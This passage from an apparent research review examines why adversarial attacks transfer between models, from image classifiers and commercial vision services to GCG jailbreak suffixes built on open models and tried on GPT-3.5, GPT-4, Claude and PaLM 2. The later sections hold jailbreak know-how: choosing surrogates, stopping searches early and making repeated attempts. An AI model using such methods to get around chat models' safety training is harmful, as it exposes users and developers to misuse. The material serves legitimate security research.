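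They tested this with images that look mislabelled to a person. They might alter a photograph of a dog slightly so that a standard classifier labels it "cat", then give it the label "cat" in the training set. After doing this to a whole training set with randomly chosen wrong labels, they trained a new classifier on it and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the new classifier was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. They then made the task harder by mapping each class to one fixed wrong class, so that the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong label. The new classifier still reached 43.7%. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

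To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five other network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred to a network of that design trained on ordinary images. The theory predicts this pattern, although five designs make a small sample.

Not all adversarial examples rely on useful features. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues take this as support for their theory, since the perturbations without useful features were also the ones that failed to transfer. A search on a single surrogate can therefore find a quirk of that surrogate, which is why Zou and colleagues used an ensemble. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*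 (2020), several groups published commentaries and rebuttals to Ilyas and colleagues' work in the journal *Distill*, and even the initial sceptics ended up replicating and extending the results.

### Two networks that compute the same function

All three accounts concern changes to the input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compare such changes with changes to a network's representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input before producing an answer. They wanted to explain why text jailbreaks had transferred between language models but image jailbreaks had not transferred between models that read images.

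Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of input $x$, a list of $H$ numbers, and let $w$ be the weights that turn it into an output:

$$f(x) = w^{\top}\phi(x)$$

Now build a second network that stores the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ for some invertible matrix $Q$, and its output weights are $\tilde w = Q^{\top}w$ to compensate. The two matrices cancel, so the second network computes the same function as the first. They still cancel when an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input:

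$$\tilde f(x+\delta) = w^{\top}Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)$$

An attack on the input therefore does exactly the same damage to both networks, however they arrange their internals. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the representation, the first network's output becomes $f(x) + w^{\top}\delta$, and the second network's becomes

$$\tilde w^{\top}\big(\tilde\phi(x)+\delta\big) = f(x) + w^{\top}Q\,\delta$$

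The matrix no longer cancels, because the attacker added the change $\delta$ after the network had switched coordinates. The damage matches for every $\delta$ only if $Q^{\top}w = w$, meaning that both networks use the same output weights. Similarly, if one of two maps of a town has north at the bottom, a street address leads to the same house on both, but "two inches to the right" does not.

How much damage survives depends on $Q$. Gupta and colleagues take the case where it is a random rotation or reflection. The strongest change of length $\epsilon$ against the first network points along $w$, so the ratio of the damage on the second network to the damage on the first is

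$$R = \frac{w^{\top}Qw}{\|w\|^2}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a randomly turned copy of itself, which has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector with $H$ coordinates. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/H$ and a typical coordinate has size about $1/\sqrt{H}$. For large $H$ the coordinate is nearly normally distributed, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ to the average absolute value:

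$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Many open models with seven or eight billion parameters have $H = 4096$. The expected size of the ratio is then $\sqrt{2/(4096\pi)} \approx 0.0125$, so on average only about 1.2% of the effect transfers. Half the time the ratio is negative, and the attack pushes the target away from the attacker's goal.

Gupta and colleagues' formula implies that the expected size of the damage falls as $1/\sqrt{H}$, so $H$ must quadruple to halve it. They describe the damage itself as falling exponentially with $H$, but only the chance of a strong transfer does. They prove that the probability of $|R|$ reaching $t$ is at most $2\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)t^2)$. At $H = 4096$, the chance of keeping at least a tenth of the damage is below three in a billion.

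If two networks give identical outputs on every input, any input attack that works on one also works on the other. Real models do not compute identical functions, though, and the mathematics does not establish how closely two similar functions agree on the unusual inputs that attackers use.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tried both kinds of attack on ten ResNet18 image classifiers that they had trained on CIFAR-10. The classifiers differed only in their random starting values and were all about 95% accurate. Using 20 images of one class, the researchers searched for a single change that would make a classifier assign them all to another class. Changes to the pixels worked on the other classifiers about as well as on the surrogate, or slightly less well. Changes to an internal layer transferred weakly or not at all, and neither larger changes nor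 ensembles of up to seven surrogates helped. Changes to the first layer transferred a little, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much at that depth.

For language models they used soft prompts, lists of 80 learned embeddings that go straight into the model in place of text. A soft prompt fits only models with the same $H$, so they sorted eight models, released from 2023 to 2025, into three groups:

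- Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B
- an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B
- Llama 2 13B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 14B

Gupta and colleagues optimised each soft prompt on one model (the surrogate) and tried it on the others in its group, with five random seeds. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5 for how helpful and harmful they were. The soft prompts rarely made the other models' replies more harmful, but even on the surrogate, some seeds produced strong attacks and others weak ones. Gupta and colleagues also ran no text attack on the same eight models. They instead compared their results with those for Zou and colleagues' suffixes, which had different targets and a different judge.

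Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models. Many soft prompts worked as well on another of the 13 as on the model they were made on. Representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between any two of these models, compared with less than 0.05 between independently developed ones.

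A second similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), distinguished the two cases less well. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent ones. CKA compares the inner products between a model's representations of different inputs, and a rotation leaves them unchanged. Two models related by a random rotation would therefore score a perfect 1, even though a representation attack transferred from one to the other would keep only about 1% of its effect.

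The text-attack experiments used 16 vision-language models from the Prismatic suite (2024), each of which combines an image encoder with a language model from the Gemma, Mistral or Llama family. The researchers used GCG to find each suffix on two surrogate models, then tested it without an image on the other 14. The same suffix could succeed on 100% of requests to one target and 0% to another. Suffixes tended to work better on models built around the same language model as the surrogates, while sharing an image encoder made little difference.

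Gupta and colleagues conclude that text attacks can transfer, and their successful attacks show this. But other attacks failed even though all 16 models received the same text, so sharing an input space is not enough for transfer. The pattern by family suggests that the suffixes exploited something particular to each language model, which is hard to explain if separately trained models compute nearly the same function. Meade and colleagues' failed transfers between open chat models also fit this interpretation.

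### What the theories imply about size

If two models computed the same function, an input attack would transfer perfectly between them, whatever their sizes. So size matters only because a larger model computes a different function, and theories differ on how this affects an attack.

Tramèr and colleagues built a small example in which extra ability protects the target. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then marked the two central pixels of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model cannot use this clue because neither pixel is informative on its own, but a quadratic model can multiply the two to get the answer. After training on the marked images, both models were still easy to fool, but attacks on one did not work on the other.

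A small surrogate could miss a large model's weaknesses in the same way. For example, if a large chat model can read a cipher that a small one cannot, a search on the small model will not discover that the large one answers harmful requests written in that cipher. But the marked digits are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether the same thing happens with any real dataset.

The theory of fragile features can support opposite predictions about how well attacks transfer from small models to larger ones. A larger model probably learns most of the useful patterns that a smaller one learns, plus others. Attacks should then transfer more easily from small to large than from large to small, because the large model also depends on patterns that the small one never learned. But those extra patterns might outweigh the few that an attack on a small surrogate has flipped. Ilyas and colleagues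 did not vary size on its own, so their results do not show which effect is stronger.

Demontis and colleagues' preference for simple surrogates doesn't imply an advantage for attackers with small models, because their "complexity" does not mean size. The simple and complex neural networks in their digit test both had two layers of 50 units but differed in regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps the weights small and the loss surface smooth. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing complexity across different learning algorithms.

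Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the strongest reason to expect transfer to grow with size. They argue that neural networks are converging on one shared way of representing the world, whatever their architecture or training data. To measure this, they find an input's nearest neighbours according to each of two models and count how many the models share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another than weak models did. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, despite having learned from text rather than pictures.

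"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that larger models converge on similar representations because they can express more functions, which makes them more likely to reach the best solution. It also proposes that general models converge because they have to perform many tasks at once, and fewer representations suit all of them.

If this is right, attacks should transfer better as the surrogate and target both grow. Attacks built on a small surrogate would transfer poorly to a much larger target, since weak models don't closely resemble strong models or each other. The risk to closed models would increase as the best open models improve.

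Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) replaced the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the difference in *From Plato to Aristotle*. After the similarity scores are calibrated, the overlap between neighbours still grows with model size, but most of the growth in CKA, a measure of similarity in overall geometry, disappears. The models' representations become more alike in which inputs are close to each other, but not in their overall geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to, and that model capacity alone is unlikely to explain the similarity, because a representation also depends on the data.

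Gupta and colleagues suggest that convergence might one day allow a single representation attack to work on every model, but the evidence for convergence doesn't establish this. Like CKA, the neighbour measure ignores rotations, so two models can have the same neighbours for every input and still use unrelated coordinates. Huh and colleagues compared models on ordinary photographs and captions, so their results also don't show whether large models represent adversarial inputs similarly.

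### Where safety training breaks the assumptions

In the classifier experiments, the surrogate and the target learn the same labels, so both are trained to call a picture of a 7 a 7. Chat models don't share labels for refusals in this way, because each developer decides what its model should refuse and trains it on different examples. Two chat models may have learned language from much the same web text and still recognise a forbidden request by different signs. An attack that exploits what both learned from the web could transfer, but one that exploits the details of one model's refusals would not. The theory of fragile features allows for both kinds of attack, but an attacker can't use it to predict which kind a given suffix is.

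Gradient alignment has a different problem because it describes small steps, and a token swap is a large one. The success of Hofer and colleagues' random swaps suggests that gradients can be a poor guide to text attacks even on the surrogate. The formula also predicts the target's loss, not whether the target complies. With some of Gupta and colleagues' successful suffixes, the targets were less likely to begin with the scripted agreeable opening than they were with failed suffixes, but they gave harmful answers in different words.

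Input attacks can transfer perfectly only if the two models respond the same way to every input, including strings that nobody would normally type. Training pushes models from different developers toward similar responses to ordinary text, but not to gibberish. Safety training can also change how a model responds to harmful requests while leaving most other behaviour alone, so two models may answer everyday questions almost identically but respond differently to the harmful requests used in jailbreaks.

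No test of these theories varies the amount of safety training. Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment comes closest, because one of its three datasets is No Robots, which they describe as a safety dataset. Soft prompts still transferred among the 13 models. But the fine-tuning lasted at most 800 steps and left the representations almost unchanged. A commercial chat model goes through much longer safety training and usually starts from different weights.

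## Laboratory and cloud tests on image classifiers

Image classifiers have no safety training, so experiments on them leave out the part of chat models that the theories explain least well. But these experiments take little enough compute to repeat on many pairs of models, and wrong labels can be counted without a judge. Researchers had a decade of such results before Zou and colleagues tried suffixes on chat models.

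### The first transferred attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to report that attacks transfer between neural networks. This surprised them, because the change that fools a network could easily have been an accident of one training run. They used six classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. Three were linear models, two were networks with two hidden layers, and one was built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. They altered the training images until one classifier misread all of them, then tested the other five on the altered images.

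Two of the networks differed only in width, with 100 and 200 units per layer. Attacks built on the wider network fooled the narrower one 20.3% of the time, while the reverse worked 6.6% of the time. Random noise caused no errors in either network, even though it changed the images more. An attacker with a small surrogate would be attacking from narrower to wider, but this result comes from a single pair of tiny networks.

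The best surrogate was a linear model with very heavy regularisation. Attacks built on it fooled the two networks 48.1% and 47% of the time, although they also changed the images more than most of the other attacks did. Transfer rates need to be compared with the target's error rate on unaltered images. As a target, the same linear model misread 21% to 25% of the images altered to fool four of the other five classifiers, but it also misread 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so few of those errors came from the attacks.

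Szegedy and colleagues also split the training images into two halves and trained networks on each. A relatively large share of the attacks still transferred, so the surrogate and the target don't need to be trained on the same examples. But both halves came from the same collection, so they were much more alike than two companies' private datasets would be.

Goodfellow and colleagues also reported that when several models misclassify the same altered image, they often give it the same wrong label. They suggested that neural networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier changes little when it is trained on a different sample of the data. They did not claim that this explained every shared mistake. If it explains most of them, an attacker should be able to choose the wrong label as well as cause an error.

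### Building a surrogate from the target's answers

In these experiments the researchers had the target's training data or similar data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) instead assumed an attacker who can only send images to a remote classifier and read the labels it returns. The attacker trains a surrogate, which the paper calls a substitute, to imitate those labels.

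The attacker starts with a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit, and asks the target to label them. A surrogate trained on so few images is poor, so the attacker needs more, but every query costs money and a flood of them may attract attention. Sending random noise did not help, because the surrogate learned nothing useful from the answers. Papernot and colleagues instead used the surrogate to choose the next queries. If $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, the next set is

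$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for image $x$, $J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the surrogate's score for that label with respect to the pixels, and $\lambda$ is the step size. Each new image lies in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, and the target's label for it helps locate the target's decision boundary. The attacker then retrains the surrogate on the larger set and repeats. The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. Finally, the attacker uses the gradient formula of Goodfellow and colleagues to build adversarial images on the surrogate.

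"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested attacks built on a surrogate model against MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded the MNIST training images of handwritten digits, and the service took 36 hours to produce a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose design they could not see. The classifier misread 84.24% of the attacks when the surrogate's training set started with 150 other MNIST images, and 78.72% when it started with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

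Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did the same with classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained and hosted. They used either a neural network or a logistic regression, a simple linear method, as the surrogate:

| Service | Queries | Misread, neural-network surrogate | Misread, logistic-regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
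| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
| Google | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Both services misclassified about 8% of ordinary test digits, so the attacks caused nearly all of these errors. Papernot and colleagues found in Amazon's documentation that its model was a logistic regression. The attackers had a surrogate of the same type, which explains the high rates for Amazon. Google did not disclose its method.

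These were commercial services, but the researchers had supplied the training data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that customers train Google's Prediction API, which Papernot and colleagues attacked, on their own data, whereas Google trained its Cloud Vision API on large amounts of its own data. A digit classifier with ten possible answers is also far easier to imitate than a general photo service.

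Papernot and colleagues also made large changes to the images, letting each pixel move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That is more than 75 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, compared with about one step for the change that turned the panda into a gibbon. People can still read the altered digits. A transfer rate for images means little without the size of the change. When Papernot and colleagues tested a classifier of their own, the transfer rate was 22.35% with a change of 0.25 and 85.22% with a change of 0.5.

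*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, explains that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data depends partly on luck, while one who trains it to imitate the target can raise the transfer rate by putting in more work. The evidence that more work steadily improves transfer is mixed. Extra rounds of queries improved transfer by 3% to 9% for smaller changes to the image and slightly reduced it for larger ones. On a classifier for German traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

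Papernot and colleagues also tested attacks within and across model types. They trained models of five types on separate samples of 10,000 digits. Attacks between two logistic regressions transferred more than 94% of the time, and attacks between two neural networks at least 49% of the time. Across types, decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, were the easiest targets, misclassifying 47% to 89% of attacks depending on the surrogate. The neural network was the hardest, misclassifying 0.82% to 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified up to 44.14%. Attacks built on a simple model can therefore work very well on other simple models and poorly on a neural network. However, the neural network's lowest rate partly reflects the attacks built on decision trees, which made much smaller changes than the rest.

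### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs it to give the wrong label the attacker chose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the two in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many categories. They tested five published networks: GoogLeNet, VGG-16, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They used 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, which removes the baseline problem in Szegedy and colleagues' results.

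Untargeted attacks transferred easily. Depending on the pair of networks, 61% to 95% of the images altered to fool one network also fooled another. Sharing an architecture gave no clear advantage. ResNet-50 mislabelled 83% of the images built on VGG-16, 82% of those built on ResNet-152 and 79% of those built on ResNet-101. That may be because all five networks had learned from the same photographs, whereas chat models from different developers usually learn from different data.

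The targeted attacks almost never transferred. The networks often mislabelled the image, but not with the label Liu and colleagues had chosen. The chosen labels were far in meaning from the true ones, which made the task harder.

Liu and colleagues' measurements of the networks suggest a reason. The boundaries around the correct label lie close together in different networks, so an image that leaves the correct region in one network will probably leave it in another. But the gradients of different networks are roughly perpendicular, so the shortest route to a particular wrong label differs between networks. At least for ImageNet, this contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that all the networks resemble one linear classifier. The gradient-alignment formula implies that attacks won't transfer between networks with perpendicular gradients, but it holds for small steps, and Liu and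 colleagues' changes averaged about 23 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. When they used changes below 2, the images still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

Katzir and Elovici discuss an objection to the idea that attacks transfer because models have similar decision boundaries. If two models had similar boundaries, they should give the same wrong label, and attacks should transfer equally well in both directions, but neither is true in practice. They answer that only the target's boundary near the particular image matters, and that two models can agree closely around one photograph and differ around the next. Where training data are sparse, the boundary's position depends partly on the random numbers used to start training.

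Liu and colleagues got targeted attacks to transfer by building them on several networks at once. A 2017 survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives the search as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i J_i(x', l')\Big) + \lambda\,\|x' - x\|$$

where $J_i(x', l')$ is the probability that the $i$-th of $k$ networks gives to the chosen label $l'$, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and the last term penalises large changes to the image. With this ensemble, a large proportion of the targeted attacks worked on a network outside it. Zou and colleagues later used the same idea for suffixes, but they added up the models' losses, whereas this formula averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The difference matters when one model resists. If three of four equally weighted networks are certain of the chosen label and the fourth gives it no chance, the averaged version has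 a loss of only $-\log 0.75 \approx 0.29$, while a sum of separate losses would be infinite. The suffix search therefore has a stronger incentive to win over every model.

Liu and colleagues also tested their adversarial images on Clarifai.com, a commercial service that labels photographs. They did not know its model or training data, its list of labels differed greatly from ImageNet's, and they sent it no queries to build a surrogate. Both untargeted and targeted attacks transferred. This test is much closer to an attack on a closed chat model than the tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google were, because Clarifai, rather than the researchers, had chosen the training data.

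Targeted attacks do not always need an ensemble to transfer. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues built targeted pixel changes on one CIFAR-10 classifier, and the changes worked nearly as well on the others. Their classifiers all had the same architecture, training set and ten labels, whereas Liu and colleagues' networks shared their data but not their architecture, and had many more labels.

### Four commercial services in 2022

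In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested whether laboratory findings like these hold for services that companies have built on their own data. They attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. The tasks were to label photographs from ten ImageNet classes and to classify faces as male or female. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings and altered 200 photographs under each, for a total of 36,000 images per task.

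Scoring was harder than in a laboratory because a commercial service returns several labels with confidence scores, drawn from its own very large list. For an image of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues decided by hand, from the responses, which labels counted as correct for each class, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold set separately for each service. An attack counted as an untargeted success if none of the remaining labels fitted the true class, and as a match if one of them fitted the wrong class that the surrogate had given.

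The first two columns of rates below are averages over all the settings with ResNet surrogates, which are roughly the rates an inexperienced attacker could expect. For the last column, Mao and colleagues shifted each pixel by the same amount, up or down at random, and tried again until the surrogate gave a wrong label or they had made 1,000 attempts.

| Service | Untargeted success | Match with the surrogate's wrong label | Untargeted success, random changes |
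|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Katzir and Elovici put the usual success rate in earlier studies at about 30% to 70%, so the average attack did much worse on these services. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the companies, because the labels and thresholds affect the results.

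The random changes did better than the average attack on every service, even though they used no gradient. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Overall size had a correlation above 0.8 with untargeted success, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change to any single pixel. Moving every pixel by the full amount makes the overall change as large as it can be. Some of the measured transfer may therefore be ordinary damage to the picture, which would also confuse a service that shared no weakness with the surrogate. Szegedy and colleagues' noise test ruled this out for their two small networks. It remains a serious possibility for the commercial services, especially because their untargeted rates also include any photographs they would have mislabelled without an attack.

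One laboratory finding that held up is that crude attacks transfer better than refined ones. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues transferred better than its repeated version, which takes many small steps and is more effective on the surrogate. Methods that search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate did worst. Mao and colleagues infer that refined attacks depend on too many details of the surrogate. Their result on the overall size of changes suggests another explanation, because the one-step method also makes larger changes.

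Mao and colleagues say their match rates partly overturn Liu and colleagues' claim that targeted attacks almost never transfer, since all four rates were clearly above zero. But their test was easier. Liu and colleagues chose target labels in advance that were far from the correct ones, whereas Mao and colleagues accepted whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, from only ten classes. A match also counted if the service gave the correct label alongside the wrong one. Targeted attack algorithms did worse than untargeted ones even at producing matches.

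Other laboratory findings did not hold on the commercial services. An earlier study of 18 classifiers had found that attacks built on VGG networks transferred widely, while attacks built on other architectures mostly worked within their own family. On the services, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception V3 were each the best surrogate for some attacks, and no architecture was best overall. A larger gap between the surrogate's raw score for the wrong label and its next-highest score did not always mean better transfer. The gap between the two labels' probabilities was a better guide.

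Mao and colleagues also reject the finding of Demontis and colleagues that simpler surrogates are better, but they define complexity by the number of layers and parameters, which Demontis and colleagues did not. Against a VGG-16 network in the laboratory, a ResNet with 34 layers was a better surrogate than one with 18 or 50. Against the commercial services, the three ResNets were equally good surrogates for attacks on photograph labelling, and the 18-layer one was best for faces. Among VGG surrogates, using 16 layers instead of 11 raised the success rate of untargeted attacks by 7.8 percentage points, while using 13 or 19 made no difference.

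They conclude that transfer peaks at some intermediate depth. The evidence for a peak is weak, because the VGG result comes from one network at each depth, and one unusually good surrogate among four could be luck. It is safer to conclude that depth had no consistent effect over the range tested, in which it varied less than threefold. In the photograph task, the choice of service accounted for 64.5% of the variation in untargeted success, and the attack algorithm for about another 24%. Pretraining and the surrogate's training data added about 1%, and depth added almost nothing.

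### Surrogates that are worse at the task

A more accurate surrogate does not always produce better attacks. Mao and colleagues compared surrogates trained from scratch with surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet. Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate. For photographs, it raised the match rate by about 2 percentage points but lowered untargeted success by about the same amount. If pretraining had simply made the surrogates more like the targets, both rates should have gone up. In the simpler task of classifying faces, pretraining helped attacks both from male to female and from female to male.

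Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, went further and stopped training early on purpose. They trained networks of five architectures on CIFAR-10, saved a copy of each after every pass through the data, and built attacks on copies from different stages. They tested the attacks on separately trained, finished networks, with the same limit on how much each attack could change a pixel.

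The best surrogates were networks taken between a quarter and half of the way through training. The five targets labelled 16% to 27% of images correctly after attacks built on a fully trained ResNet18, but only 2% to 6% after attacks built on a partly trained copy. Stopping early also helped on ImageNet, though the gains were smaller for most pairs of networks. Attacks from a partly trained DenseNet121 left a ResNet18 with 5.31% accuracy, compared with 17.08% for attacks from the fully trained version. The exception was MobileNetV2, which gained almost nothing as a surrogate from stopping early and was slightly better fully trained against three of the five targets.

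Miller and Vosoughi attribute the gain to a smoother loss surface with fewer local peaks, the property Demontis and colleagues found useful. The pair chose the best stage after seeing the results on the targets, which a real attacker could not do. However, for all except one of the attack methods, the same stage was best for every target, so an attacker could find it by practising on their own networks.

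A surrogate cannot be too inaccurate, however. Mao and colleagues found that a two-layer network, the most complex type that Demontis and colleagues had used, labelled only about 15% of the ten-class photographs correctly, which is not much better than guessing. They considered the network too simple to serve as a surrogate.

### Wrong labels and harmful answers

Scoring these experiments is straightforward only when every model has the same list of labels and the same correct answer. This scoring did not work even for photographs when Mao and colleagues tested commercial services. Chat models have no list of labels, so attacks on them can't be scored this way.

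A jailbreak is more like a targeted attack than an untargeted one. Getting any reply other than a refusal, even a nonsensical one, is like causing any wrong label, while getting specific, usable harmful information is like causing one chosen label. Scoring responses by refusal phrases therefore measures something close to untargeted transfer, and a strict rubric measures something closer to targeted transfer. Liu and colleagues' networks gave most of the altered photographs a wrong label but almost never the chosen one. Mitra's Gemma results fell in the same way when success required a harmful answer rather than any reply that was not a refusal.

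Someone altering a photograph has to keep it looking the same, and in most of these studies attacks transferred better when larger changes were allowed. Jailbreakers have no such limit, so image results obtained with very small changes may understate how well jailbreaks transfer.

Papernot and colleagues' procedure is harder to apply to chat models. Its 800 queries were enough to imitate a classifier that chooses among ten digits, and each answer showed on which side of a boundary an image lay. A chat model's reply to one harmful request gives much less information about how it would respond to a differently worded one. The largest difference is scale. The deepest network in any of these tests had 152 layers and the shallowest ResNet had 18, while Hofer and colleagues' largest target had nearly sixty times as many parameters as their surrogate.

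## Suffix attacks tried on commercial chat models

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues tested suffixes built on open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters against public chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran the GCG search three times. Two runs used Vicuna 7B and 13B together as the surrogate and differed only in random seed, and the third added Guanaco 7B and 13B. Each run optimized a suffix on 25 harmful requests for 500 steps and kept the version with the lowest loss.

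The researchers then tried the suffixes on 388 other harmful requests. The targets were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Claude Instant 1 ("Claude 1" below), Claude 2, and Google's PaLM 2. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request that also asks for an agreeable opening | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
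| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four strings succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The low rates for plain requests show that the scoring rarely counted an ordinary refusal as a success, though it could still count a vague or useless answer as one. Elsewhere, Zou and colleagues report slightly higher totals for the OpenAI models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

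### How much came from counting any success

The last row of the table gives the headline results, which count a request as a success if any of four strings worked: the three short suffixes or the long one that joins them. On GPT-4 the best single suffix reached 34.5%, and trying all four strings added 12.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the total. On PaLM 2 it added 29.9 points, nearly half. PaLM 2 also had more chances to give a harmful reply, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each input and counted a success if any was harmful. Its 66% success rate therefore allows up to 32 replies per request.

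On GPT-3.5, the long string alone raised the success rate from 47.4% to 79.6%. Counting a request as a success if any attempt worked raised it to 86.6%. On Claude 2, this way of counting added about one request, from 7 of the 388 to 8.

Even the single-suffix figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because the Vicuna row gives the better of two suffixes and an attacker would not know in advance which one that was. The any-success rate is a reasonable estimate of a persistent attacker's chances of success, since anyone can send four messages, but it is a poor estimate of how often a given suffix transfers.

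The researchers tried each plain request in only one wording, or two counting the version with the agreeable opening. On GPT-3.5, one of them reworded the requests that the suffixes had failed on, taking at most 30 seconds on each, and brought the success rate to nearly 100%.

Joining the suffixes into one longer string worked less well on GPT-4 than using the short ones, because GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked what the user meant. Adding Guanaco to the surrogate models seems to have raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but the rate on GPT-4 fell. Only one search included Guanaco, so the difference could come from the extra surrogates or from chance in that search.

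### Longer searches, weaker transfer

Midway through the search on all four surrogates, Zou and colleagues saw transfer to outside models start to fall while the loss levelled off. They call this a sign of potential overfitting, meaning that the suffix may have become too specific to the surrogates to work as well on other models.

The early swaps probably exploit something that many chat models share, since they make all four surrogates much more likely to agree. Once no such swaps remain, the search can still lower the loss slightly by choosing tokens that happen to suit these four models. The loss doesn't penalise swaps that weaken the suffix on other models.

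Because the researchers kept the suffix with the lowest loss, stopping earlier might have given higher transfer rates than those they published. An attacker would have trouble knowing when to stop, since the loss on the surrogates does not show when transfer peaks. They could test intermediate suffixes on the target, where its owner might notice, or leave one open model out of the search and track the success rate on that. The evidence for stopping early is one curve from one search, but it resembles what Mao and colleagues saw on commercial image services, where a one-step attack transferred better than its iterative version.

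### What Vicuna learned from ChatGPT

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was the easiest closed target because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the 86.6% success rate partly reflects Vicuna's training. Their table gives this explanation mixed support. Suffixes built only on Vicuna succeeded 34.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 34.5% on GPT-4 and 31.7% on PaLM 2, which Vicuna was not trained to imitate. These comparisons may understate GPT-3.5's relative vulnerability, because GPT-4 answered more of the requests without a suffix and PaLM 2 had eight chances at each one. Still, the success rate was much higher on GPT-3.5 than on the others only with the Guanaco suffix and the joined string.

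The researchers also built suffixes on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. Averaged over the closed models, these suffixes did better than those built on the other surrogates tested. The explanation predicts a gain on Claude in particular, but an average over several models can't show whether that happened.

### GPT-4 becomes harder, GPT-3.5 does not

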